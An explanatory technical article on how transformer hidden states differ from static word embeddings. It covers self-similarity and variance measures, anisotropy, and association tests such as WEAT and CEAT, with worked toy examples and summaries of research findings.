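# Why the hidden states of transformer language models cannot be analysed like static word embeddings

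## What are static embeddings and hidden states?

A static embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a word and stays the same in every text. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe, which made static embeddings popular in the 2010s, use a large body of text to build a table with one vector per word. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. A hidden state is also a vector, but a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes a new one at every position in a text from the word at that position and the words before it.

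Static embeddings and hidden states are easy to confuse because both are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, both carry some of a word's meaning, and researchers often call both "embeddings". It is also tempting to analyse them in the same way because good tools exist for finding a word's nearest neighbours in a table of static embeddings, doing arithmetic on meanings, and plotting the whole table. Whether those tools still work on hidden states depends on what a hidden state is, and the quickest way to find out is to follow a text through a model.

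### Tokens and the embedding matrix

Before a language model can process a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The finite list of all tokens a model knows is its vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which becomes 36 tokens when split into characters but only seven when split into words. Splitting into characters makes sequences very long, while a vocabulary of whole words has to be huge and still has no entry for a new word. Current models use a compromise, with a vocabulary that contains common words such as "is", fragments such as "cious" and "ing" for building other words, and single characters for anything the longer tokens don't cover.

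The embedding matrix $E$ contains a static embedding for each token in the vocabulary. With $N$ tokens and $d$ numbers per vector, $E$ has $N$ rows and $d$ columns, and row $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses this layout; Phuong and Hutter use the transpose, with one column per token, which contains the same numbers.) Training sets these numbers, and they don't change afterwards. So every transformer language model contains a table of the same general kind as word2vec's, a fixed set of $N$ points in a $d$-dimensional space.

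### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. The description below covers GPT-type transformers, which predict the next token from the tokens so far.

The model begins the pass by looking up the row of $E$ for the token at each position $i$. In the GPT-2 design, it then adds a vector $p_i$ that depends only on the position. Many later models instead encode position during the attention step, so they start from the row of $E$ alone.

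Then come the layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. In attention, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, and a function called the softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values:

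$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{u \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{m})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $m$ is the length of the query vectors. Real models run many such "heads" side by side and combine their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the job of these heads as moving information from one position to another. The feed-forward step does no such thing. It takes the vector at a single position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number and multiplies by a second matrix.

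Neither step replaces the vector it starts from. The model adds the output of each to what is already there, so that after any number of layers the vector at a position is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have contributed. In the notation of Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, one layer does this:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

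(Models also rescale the vectors before most of these steps, a detail that matters little here.)

The model uses the unembedding matrix $W$ to turn the last hidden state into a score for each token. Like $E$, $W$ has $N$ rows and $d$ columns, and some models use the same numbers for both. The score of token $t$ is the dot product of row $w_t$ with the last hidden state, and a softmax over all $N$ scores gives the probability of each token coming next. Despite its name, unembedding does not undo embedding. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers, only the two matrices. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows that one. After "Barack", it should give "Obama" a high score, whereas a true inverse would return "Barack".

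### The hidden state as a function

A hidden state $h(x, i, l)$ is the model's vector for text $x$ at position $i$ after layer $l$. This vector depends on the whole text in models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, but only on the text up to position $i$ in GPT-type models.

At layer 0, the hidden state $h(x, i, 0) = e_{x_i} + p_i$ depends only on the token and its position. It is the sum of one row from a table of tokens and one row from a table of positions, so every "bank" at position seven gets the same vector. Apart from position, layer 0 is still a lookup. The first attention step changes this, as a toy example with two dimensions shows.

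This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, with embeddings bank = (1, 1), river = (0, 2) and money = (2, 0), and ignores position. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the embedding table, "bank" is exactly midway between the other two tokens, with a cosine of 0.71 to each.

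Now run the text "river bank" through one attention step whose query, key and value matrices leave vectors as they are. The query at "bank" is (1, 1). Its dot product with "bank" is 2 and its dot product with "river" is also 2, so the softmax gives each a weight of one half. The step therefore adds half of "bank" and half of "river" to "bank":

$$(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, 2) = (1.5,\ 2.5).$$

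With "money bank" the same arithmetic gives (2.5, 1.5).

| Vector for "bank" | Value | Cosine with "river" | Cosine with "money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the embedding matrix | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After attention, beside "river" | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| After attention, beside "money" | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The two occurrences of "bank" began as the same vector and now have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Word order also affects the vector. In "bank river", "bank" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its vector becomes (2, 2), twice as long but still midway between the others.

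Suppose the toy model also uses its embedding matrix as its unembedding matrix. Before attention, the vector for "bank" gives all three tokens a score of 2, and so a probability of one third each. After attention, in the context "river bank", the scores are 4 for "bank", 5 for "river" and 3 for "money", which the softmax turns into 24, 67 and 9 percent. The toy model predicts poorly, since it would continue "river bank" with "river", but real models use the same mechanism. GPT-3 passes each vector through 96 layers of attention, with feed-forward steps in between.

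After the lookup, every step is smooth arithmetic on vectors, so we can take derivatives of these steps. The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which output coordinate $j$ changes when only input coordinate $k$ changes. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input closely approximates the resulting change in the output.

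### How researchers analyse a table of word vectors

Word2vec and GloVe produce a table with one vector for each vocabulary item, and these vectors do not change after they are looked up. The methods for studying the table all compare vectors with the finite set of vectors in it. We call these methods "vocabulary-based analysis".

Static embeddings have structure because they are trained on which words occur near each other. The "skip-gram" version of word2vec learns vectors that predict the words near a given word. GloVe starts from counts of how often words occur together, and its training pushes the dot product of two word vectors towards the logarithm of the probability that the words co-occur. The Stanford NLP page for GloVe gives the example of "ice" and "steam". Both often occur near "water" and rarely near "fashion", so those words don't distinguish them. But the ratio of a word's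 probability of occurring near "ice" to its probability of occurring near "steam" is high for "solid" and low for "gas". The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this contrast in meaning becomes a difference between vectors.

The simplest use of a table is to list a word's nearest neighbours. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Several of these are frog genera or families that few people would think of.

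Analogies go a step further. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", one computes

$$X = \text{vec(biggest)} - \text{vec(big)} + \text{vec(small)}$$

and searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $X$. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the paper that introduced word2vec, put together 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions of this sort. They counted an answer as right only if the top word was exactly the expected one, so that even a synonym was a mistake. Skip-gram vectors of 640 dimensions got 55 percent of the semantic and 59 percent of the syntactic questions right, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words to choose from.

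That is impressive, though the procedure helps a little by excluding the words of the question from the search. Otherwise "small" would be a strong candidate, since vec(small) is one of the terms in $X$. $X$ is also not the vector of any word, and can be interpreted with this method only by finding the nearest row of the table.

The principal components of a set of vectors are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Plotting word vectors along the first two components shows many words at once in two dimensions. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, a follow-up paper by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), did this with 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals. In the plot, the offset from country to capital was fairly consistent, although the model had not been explicitly taught what a capital is.

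The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, turns such comparisons into a statistic. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. WEAT takes two sets of target words of equal size, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of a single word $w$ is

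$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b),$$

and the test statistic is the difference between the two target sets:

$$s(X, Y, A, B) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B).$$

The p-value is the share of all possible splits of the pooled target words into two halves that give a larger statistic than the original split into $X$ and $Y$. The effect size is the mean association of $X$ minus that of $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words. It cannot exceed 2 when $X$ and $Y$ are the same size.

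In one test, Caliskan and colleagues used eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on) as targets, and eight career words and eight family words as attributes. In a GloVe table trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, they found male names closer to career and female names closer to family. The effect size was 1.81, with a p-value below 0.001 based on the 12,870 ways to split the sixteen names into two equal groups. They warn against comparing this effect size with those from the human test, since the "subjects" here are words and not people. The result also shows only how the two groups of names differ, not how strongly either group by itself is associated with careers.

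### What these methods rely on

Nearest neighbours, analogies, principal components and WEAT look rather different, but they all depend on the same three properties of the table.

The table has to be a closed list, because a claim such as "closer to Paris than to any other word" is about every row, and one can check every row only if there are finitely many. The tables are long (the GloVe table that Caliskan and colleagues used has 2.2 million rows of 300 numbers each), but a computer can search one in seconds.

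Each item also has to have one vector, so that $\cos(\text{bank}, \text{river})$ is a single number that depends only on the two words. This is a simplification even for static embeddings, because words can have several senses and the table combines them in one vector. Caliskan and colleagues had this problem with names like "Will", so they measured how far each name's vector lay from the centre of all the name vectors and discarded the farthest fifth.

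Another way to repair the table is to add rows. Static embeddings remain in use where models must be small and fast, and in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained tables on English Wikipedia with separate vectors for "run" the verb and "run" the noun. On a benchmark of 3,500 verb pairs, the correlation between the cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.270 to 0.303 at 100 dimensions with a narrow context window. Nouns gained much less. The table grew from 1.77 million rows to 2.06 million, and averaging a word's rows back into one removed most of the gain for verbs. The larger table is still a table, so every method above works on it as before.

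The third requirement is that all the vectors share one space, because a cosine between two vectors is meaningful only if their coordinates mean the same thing. Two word2vec tables from separate training runs can be equally good but have unrelated coordinates, so comparing "frog" in one with "toad" in the other gives noise. The same caution applies to comparing vectors from different layers of a transformer. In a blog post on contextual vectors, the Stanford AI Lab treats each layer as having its own representation space, so it measures how similar the vectors for "dog" are across sentences separately for each layer.

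The toy example shows how a method runs into trouble without these properties. WEAT's association score for "bank", with "river" as the only word in $A$ and "money" as the only word in $B$, is 0 in the embedding matrix. After one attention step, it is +0.34 in one text and −0.34 in the other. Both scores are correct, but the association of "bank" is now defined only for a given text and layer.

### The tables inside a language model

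Vocabulary-based analysis can still be used on the parts of a transformer that are tables, such as the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each matrix has a fixed number of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, all in the same space, and researchers still study them much as they studied word2vec.

For example, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. The decomposition breaks the matrix into pairs, each made up of a direction in the space of hidden states and a pattern of scores across the vocabulary. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies the direction into the pattern. To interpret a pair, Miyashita lists the 20 tokens whose scores rise most along the direction. This takes five lines of code and doesn't require running the model. In the largest of the three models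 studied, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the matrix has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns.

Some of the lists have a clear theme. In GPT-OSS-120B, the list for the strongest direction contains punctuation and words like "and" and "the", and the list for a weaker one contains programming terms such as "Instances", "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the list for the strongest direction is mostly English words spelt with the long s, which printers stopped using around 1800. This suggests that the training data included many scanned old books.

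This analysis has three limitations. Reversing the signs of both singular vectors in a pair leaves the decomposition unchanged, so every direction has two ends, but Miyashita's code lists the tokens at only one of them. The code also keeps the component that all rows share, which raises every score equally and so doesn't affect the prediction, but may account for part of the very large first singular value in Gemma (410, against 107 for the second). Finally, the study covers only the 30 strongest directions out of thousands.

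In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that encode very frequent tokens. They worked backwards from word frequencies to the hidden state that would predict them, removed one singular direction at a time from it, and measured how much the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing the strongest and the weakest directions changed the scores most. Filtering out both groups improved the models' vectors for whole texts on tasks such as retrieval, by up to 14.1 percent on a standard benchmark.

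Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state that lies along the unembedding matrix's weakest 5 percent of directions with its average value, and compared this with random changes of the same length. The replacement changed the scores less than the random changes did, as expected, since the matrix barely amplifies those directions. But on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random changes did.

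An example from Xu helps explain this. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change which word is preferred, but a far smaller change in the difference between the scores can reverse the preference. A singular value measures how much the vocabulary varies along a direction, counting every token equally, even though nearly all of them are implausible as the next token. The few plausible tokens can differ along a direction where the rest hardly vary. The effect is uneven across documents, with a tenth of them accounting for most of the extra loss in prediction quality.

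Wu and colleagues improve a model's vectors by deleting directions that Xu finds important. The two findings are probably compatible, because common words are noise when comparing two texts by topic but are often among the most likely candidates when predicting the next token.

Xu's decomposition needs only the matrix, but the matrix alone wasn't enough to find out which directions matter for prediction. For that, Xu had to run each model on 1,536 documents and collect the hidden states.

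## How much of a word's hidden states can one vector capture?

A word that occurs a thousand times in a corpus has one row in a static embedding table, but a thousand hidden states in every layer of a transformer. If those hidden states are nearly the same, one vector can represent them all, and vocabulary-based analysis carries over to them with little loss. If they differ a lot, they might form one group for each sense of an ambiguous word, in which case a table with one row per sense would be enough, or they might spread out with no clear groups.

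### The 2019 measurements

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. Ethayarajh took sentences from a benchmark for sentence similarity, in which the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog on a road and another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five contexts.

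The first measure is self-similarity. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the hidden states of word $w$ in $n$ contexts, all from layer $l$, then

$$\text{SelfSim}_l(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j, h_k).$$

This is the average cosine over all pairs of contexts. It equals 1 if context makes no difference.

The second measure is maximum explainable variance, or MEV. Stack the same $n$ vectors into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and take

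$$\text{MEV}_l(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

The maximum explainable variance (MEV) of a word is the share of its hidden states' total squared length that lies along the best single direction. It is meant as an upper limit on how well any static embedding could replace those states. In the toy example with "river bank" and "money bank", the two states of "bank" are (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5). Their self-similarity is 0.88. Their singular values are 4 and 1, so the MEV is 4²/(4² + 1²) = 16/17, or 94 percent.

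Raw values of these measures can mislead because hidden states are anisotropic, meaning that they point in a narrow range of directions. In GPT-2, the hidden states of two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's own occurrences are less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts from each measure a baseline computed for the same layer. The baseline for self-similarity is the average cosine between random words, and for MEV it is the share of variance that the first component explains across randomly chosen words.

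With this correction, self-similarity falls from lower to higher layers in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer it is close to zero. In ELMo, the hidden states of words in the same sentence become more alike in higher layers. In BERT, they mostly become less alike but stay more alike than those of random words. In GPT-2, they are no more alike than those of random words in most layers.

In the best-known result on MEV, one vector explained, on average, less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's hidden states in every layer of every model tested. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for hidden states even in the best case.

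### What the 5 percent figure measures

The figure seems to imply that you can predict almost nothing about a hidden state from knowing the word. This is hard to reconcile with later measurements, and it doesn't follow from the formula for maximum explainable variance (MEV).

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, ran 739,106 sentences from a corpus of books through six models of the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. For each token they split the average squared length of its hidden states into two parts:

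$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h \rVert^2}_{Q} = \underbrace{\lVert \operatorname{mean}\, h \rVert^2}_{M} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h - \operatorname{mean}\, h \rVert^2}_{V}.$$

$M$ is the squared length of the token's mean vector, and $V$ is the spread around that vector. In layer 6 of BERT, "once" has $Q = 494.1$ and $M = 239.9$, while "winked" has $Q = 485.6$ and $M = 404.5$. So the mean vector accounts for 49 percent of the squared length for "once" and 83 percent for "winked".

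MEV, as the formula defines it, can never be smaller than $M/Q$. The direction of the mean captures at least $M/Q$ of the squared length, and the first singular direction captures at least as much as any other direction. MEV should therefore be at least 49 percent for "once" and 83 percent for "winked". But Ethayarajh reports an average below 5 percent for all layers of BERT, even before subtracting the baseline. A difference in corpus or BERT version can't explain such a large gap. The discrepancy is even larger for ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, so the formula gives exactly 100 percent, but the reported figure is below 5 percent, as it is for ELMo's other layers.

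The reported percentages probably measure variance around each word's mean. This is the usual meaning of "variance", but it differs from the share of squared length that one vector captures. In the toy example, the mean of the two "bank" vectors is (2, 2), and they differ from it only along the line from "river" to "money". That line explains 100 percent of the variance around the mean, and the direction of the mean itself explains none of it. The mean still accounts for 94 percent of the squared length, which cannot be inferred from either percentage.

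Subtracting a baseline raises a separate issue. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of three parts at right angles to one another: one shared by all states in the layer, one shared by all states of the same word, and one specific to the occurrence. In the table below, the word part and the occurrence part each have a squared length of 1, and the length of the common part varies. "Centring" means subtracting the average of all states in the layer before taking cosines.

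| Squared length of the common part | Cosine, random words | Cosine, same word | Same word minus baseline | Same word after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The balance between word and context is the same in all three rows, and centring gives the same result each time. The subtracted score falls almost to zero because the common part still increases the vector lengths that the cosine divides by. The subtracted score can never exceed one minus the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer the baseline is nearly 1, so the score must be near zero however much the states depend on context.

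This casts doubt on the size of the effects Ethayarajh found in higher layers, but the trend still holds. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira compared the spread of states within each token with the spread between the tokens' means, which excludes the common part. The within-token share of the variance grew with depth in all six models.

### A few very large coordinates

Part of the anisotropy comes from a few dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that these dimensions dominate the similarity between hidden states but contribute little to the model's behaviour.

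A single large coordinate can account for most of the cosine between two vectors. Suppose each vector has 768 coordinates, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and one coordinate is always 50 while the other 767 are +1 or −1 at random. The dot product of two such vectors is about 2,500 and their squared lengths are 3,267, so their cosine is about 0.77. Without the large coordinate, it would be close to 0.

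Centring removes a large coordinate if it is the same in every state, but large coordinates often vary a lot too. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore compared states with and without dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation. Some results hardly changed, but in the largest Pythia model they studied, the overlap between differences among words and the difference between nouns and verbs fell from 2.3 percent to 0.55 percent with rescaling. Both overlaps are small, but a fourfold change from rescaling alone is a good reason to report results both ways.

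Some researchers also question whether average cosine is a good measure of anisotropy. A perfectly round cloud of points far from the origin has a high average cosine, even though it varies equally in all directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses both average cosine and IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread across the dimensions and gives such a cloud the top score of 1.

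Newer models are also anisotropic, at least when measured by average cosine similarity. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the similarity between random words in Llama models jumps at the second layer, falls again, stays fairly level in the middle layers and mostly rises towards the end. GPT-2 shows a different pattern, so a correction developed for one model may not suit another.

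### Newer estimates of the word's share

Houghton and colleagues come closest to repeating the 5 percent test on newer models, but they use a better-behaved measure. They calculate how much the squared error falls when they predict each hidden state with a single vector for its word, the mean of that word's hidden states, instead of the mean of all hidden states. The part common to all words therefore doesn't affect the result.

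The experiments used six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were from the Pythia family, and three were trained on the BabyLM corpus, which is much smaller than Pythia's training data. One set of test words contained 78 that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and the other contained 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. In the deepest layer, the word accounted for 19 to 38 percent of the variation in hidden states. Grammatical class accounted for another 1 to 3 percent, and the particular combination of word and class (what is special about "walk" as a verb) for 2 to 8 percent. The remaining 56 to 72 percent was specific to the context.

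So one vector per word captures much more than 5 percent, but less than half. The share shrinks as models get larger. For the noun-verb words it was 36, 31 and 26 percent in the three BabyLM models, and 22, 20 and 19 percent in the three Pythia models. These numbers depend on the choice of words, and words that can be both nouns and verbs may well vary more than most. Extrapolating from 1.4 billion parameters to today's far larger models would also be risky.

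*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups hidden states by the next token in the text instead of the current one. Within these groups, 79 to 91 percent of the variance remained in every model except GPT-2 XL, where 69 percent remained. States near the end of the model therefore differ a great deal even when they precede the same token. This suggests that neither the current token nor the next one comes close to determining the state, but it is not a second estimate of the current word's share.

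A difference that accounts for little of the variance can still be easy to detect. After removing the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell a single word's noun uses from its verb uses. The classifier was right 94 percent of the time in the largest Pythia model, against 50 percent for guessing, even though the word-specific difference between nouns and verbs made up only about 7 percent of the variation in that model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, context can move a state a long way without moving it much along the direction the classifier uses.

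One can know exactly which word a hidden state belongs to and still be unable to predict most of the state from the word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2020) found that input tokens largely keep their identity through the layers of BERT, although it gets harder to recover with depth. In GPT-type models the identity is always recoverable in principle, because *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different states.

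### Senses or a continuum of uses

Several vectors might capture a word better than one. In Stanford AI Lab's example, a model might have one vector for "mouse" the rodent and another for the computer device, or infinitely many vectors, each specific to its context.

Ethayarajh's best evidence for the second option is about function words. "The", "of", "and" and "to" have among the lowest self-similarities of all words, yet hardly anyone would say that "the" has many senses. If each word had just one vector per sense, the vectors for these words should vary least. This argument avoids most of the trouble with the baseline, because the baseline is the same for every word in a layer and subtracting it doesn't change how the words rank.

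Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's measurements are consistent with this. "Once", which appears on standard lists of function words, has about three times the spread of "winked" (254.2 against 81.1), and across BERT's vocabulary the spread increases with token frequency. In GPT-type models, a plausible reason is that the state at "the" has to help predict the next word, and almost all the information useful for that comes from the earlier text.

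Ethayarajh inferred from the function words that a word's hidden states vary because of the variety of its contexts, not its number of senses. In *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics*, Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2021) examined this more closely in BERT, using 800 sentences and the same self-similarity score. They confirmed that self-similarity falls in deeper layers, but concluded that neither the number of senses nor the variety of contexts explains the variation by itself. They also object to treating function words as one class, because a preposition like "in" has some meaning of its own, while an article has very little.

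Hidden states still reflect a word's senses to some extent. Sevastjanova and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira cite a similar finding for "cell" in ELMo. The evidence rules out a short list with exactly one vector per sense, but it is compatible with loose clusters that have a lot of variation inside them, which seem most likely. A table with a row for each sense would then be more accurate than one with a row for each word, but it would still miss the variation within the clusters.

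### What an average over contexts retains

Written out in full, the sum that makes up a hidden state in a GPT-type model has at least one term that doesn't depend on context:

$$h = e + p + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{attention} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{feed-forward} + b.$$

Here $e$ is the token's row in the embedding matrix, $p$ is the position vector in models that add one, and $b$ collects the biases, which are constant vectors that the layers add regardless of the text. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) splits the states of BERT in a similar way. BERT rescales the vector after each addition, so every term in its split is also multiplied by scaling factors that depend on the text.

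The single vector closest to all of a word's hidden states is the average of the whole sum, which can be far from $e$. A later layer can add $-e$, which cancels the embedding in the total even though $e$ is still a term in the formula. The attention and feed-forward terms are also not purely contextual, because their averages depend on the word. If texts with "bank" usually mention money, then attention will usually add something about money to "bank".

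These averages turn out to be fairly predictable. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, recorded for each attention head how much attention a token $s$ pays on average to a token $t$, and called this number $P_{st}$. They then estimated what the head adds to the mean state of $s$ as

$$\hat{z}_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t),$$

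where $c_t$ is the mean state of token $t$ and $v$ is the head's usual calculation of a value from a state. Starting from the embedding matrix, they added these estimates for all heads, applied the feed-forward step once to the result, and repeated this for each layer. At no point did they correct the prediction with measured states.

The 1,000 most frequent tokens make up about two thirds of ordinary text. For these tokens in GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true means, after centring, was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. The method also worked well for Gemma-2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, but less well for Llama models. Running each token through the model alone predicted its mean less accurately at every layer.

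The method can also test how much a model relies on context. Adler and colleagues replaced the attention heads in Pythia models with these averages. Early in training, this didn't change the quality of the predictions, even in a model with 12 billion parameters, so the models were behaving much like a table of averages. A difference in quality appeared around the time when models learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

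One can also use the averages outside the model as a new static table. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) tried two ways of building such a table. Giving the model a word with no context produced very poor vectors, while averaging the word's hidden states over many sentences worked much better. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021) describes both methods and compares them with its own.

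Gupta and Jaggi proposed distilling a table of static vectors from the model instead. They trained the vectors to predict a word from the rest of its sentence, as the existing method Sent2vec does, but took the sentence's vector from BERT's hidden states. They tested the tables on five sets of word pairs by correlating the cosine between each pair's vectors with human ratings of similarity.

| Static vectors | Average correlation with human ratings |
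|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.465 |
| FastText | 0.528 |
| Skip-gram, trained on the same text as the distilled vectors | 0.541 |
| BERT, averaged over contexts (best layer) | 0.543 |
| Sent2vec, trained on the same text | 0.556 |
| RoBERTa, averaged over contexts (best layer) | 0.560 |
| BERT, distilled | 0.603 |

Averaging and distillation both beat GloVe, which had about 650 times as much training text as the distilled vectors. This is decent evidence that a word's hidden states have a common core of meaning. But the comparison with GloVe overstates the case for plain averaging, because skip-gram and Sent2vec did about as well as averaging when trained on the same text. RoBERTa's best layer was layer 0, before any attention is applied. Distillation clearly beat Sent2vec, which has a very similar training method, so that improvement probably comes from BERT's use of context.

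Ethayarajh had also built a table with one vector per word, the first principal component of that word's hidden states. The table from BERT's first layer scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, against 0.194 for GloVe. This comparison may have put GloVe at a disadvantage, since Gupta and Jaggi measured 0.376 for it on the same test. Vectors from higher layers did worse, and those from GPT-2's last layer solved only 2 percent of the analogies in the word2vec test set. All these benchmarks present words without context, so they measure only the part of a hidden state that a static vector can hold.

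Researchers still average over contexts when they want one vector per word from a current model. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared averaging with other methods in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model repeatedly choose, from 16 words, the two most related to a given noun. From 12.5 million such choices, they calculated each model's similarity for every pair of 5,000 nouns. They then correlated these similarities with the cosines between centred hidden states.

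The correlation across all layers and models was 0.35 when a noun's vector was the average of its hidden states in 50 natural sentences. It was 0.43 with the single prompt "What is the meaning of the word", followed by the noun, and 0.46 with the instructions of the choice task. The averages also matched best much later in the network, at around 72 percent of its depth instead of 30 percent. Even the similarities in FastText, a static table, agreed better with the states from single prompts (0.21) than with the averages (0.15).

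Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts mixes a word's senses and topics, which dilutes what the model represents when the word itself is in focus. Leftover noise is a less likely explanation, because averaging over 50 independent contexts leaves only a fiftieth of the context-specific variance.

A fixed prompt also produces a lookup table, because if the text before the noun is always the same, the hidden state at the noun depends only on the noun. Each prompt gives its own table, and Schiekiera and colleagues' results show that the choice of prompt affects which words come out as similar.

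### Association tests with many vectors per word

WEAT gives a single effect size for static embeddings because each word has only one vector. A transformer gives each word many hidden states, one for each context it appears in. If each of the 16 names and 16 attribute words in the test about careers and family has 1,000 contexts, there are $1000^{32} = 10^{96}$ ways to choose one vector per word, and each choice is a valid WEAT.

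Guo and Caliskan (2021), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dealt with this by sampling. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, draws one context at random for each word, computes the usual effect size from the hidden states, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a distribution of effect sizes. To summarise it, they borrow a formula that medical researchers use to combine the results of many trials:

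$$\text{combined effect} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, d_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the effect size in draw $i$, $s_i^2$ is its estimated error variance, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between draws. In ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2, they found evidence of all the biases they tested for, but the size of the same bias varied with the contexts.

Anisotropy distorts the effect size less than it distorts self-similarity. A component shared by all hidden states shrinks the differences between cosines, but the effect size is computed by dividing by the standard deviation of those differences, which shrinks too. If the shared component is about equally large in every state, most of the shrinkage cancels.

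The choice of corpus is a bigger concern, because the combined effect depends on the mix of texts as well as the model. In the toy example, the association of "bank" with "river" over "money" is +0.34 in one text and −0.34 in the other. If three quarters of the sampled texts are about finance, the average is −0.17, a value that occurs in none of the texts. With a corpus about fishing, the same model would get a positive average.

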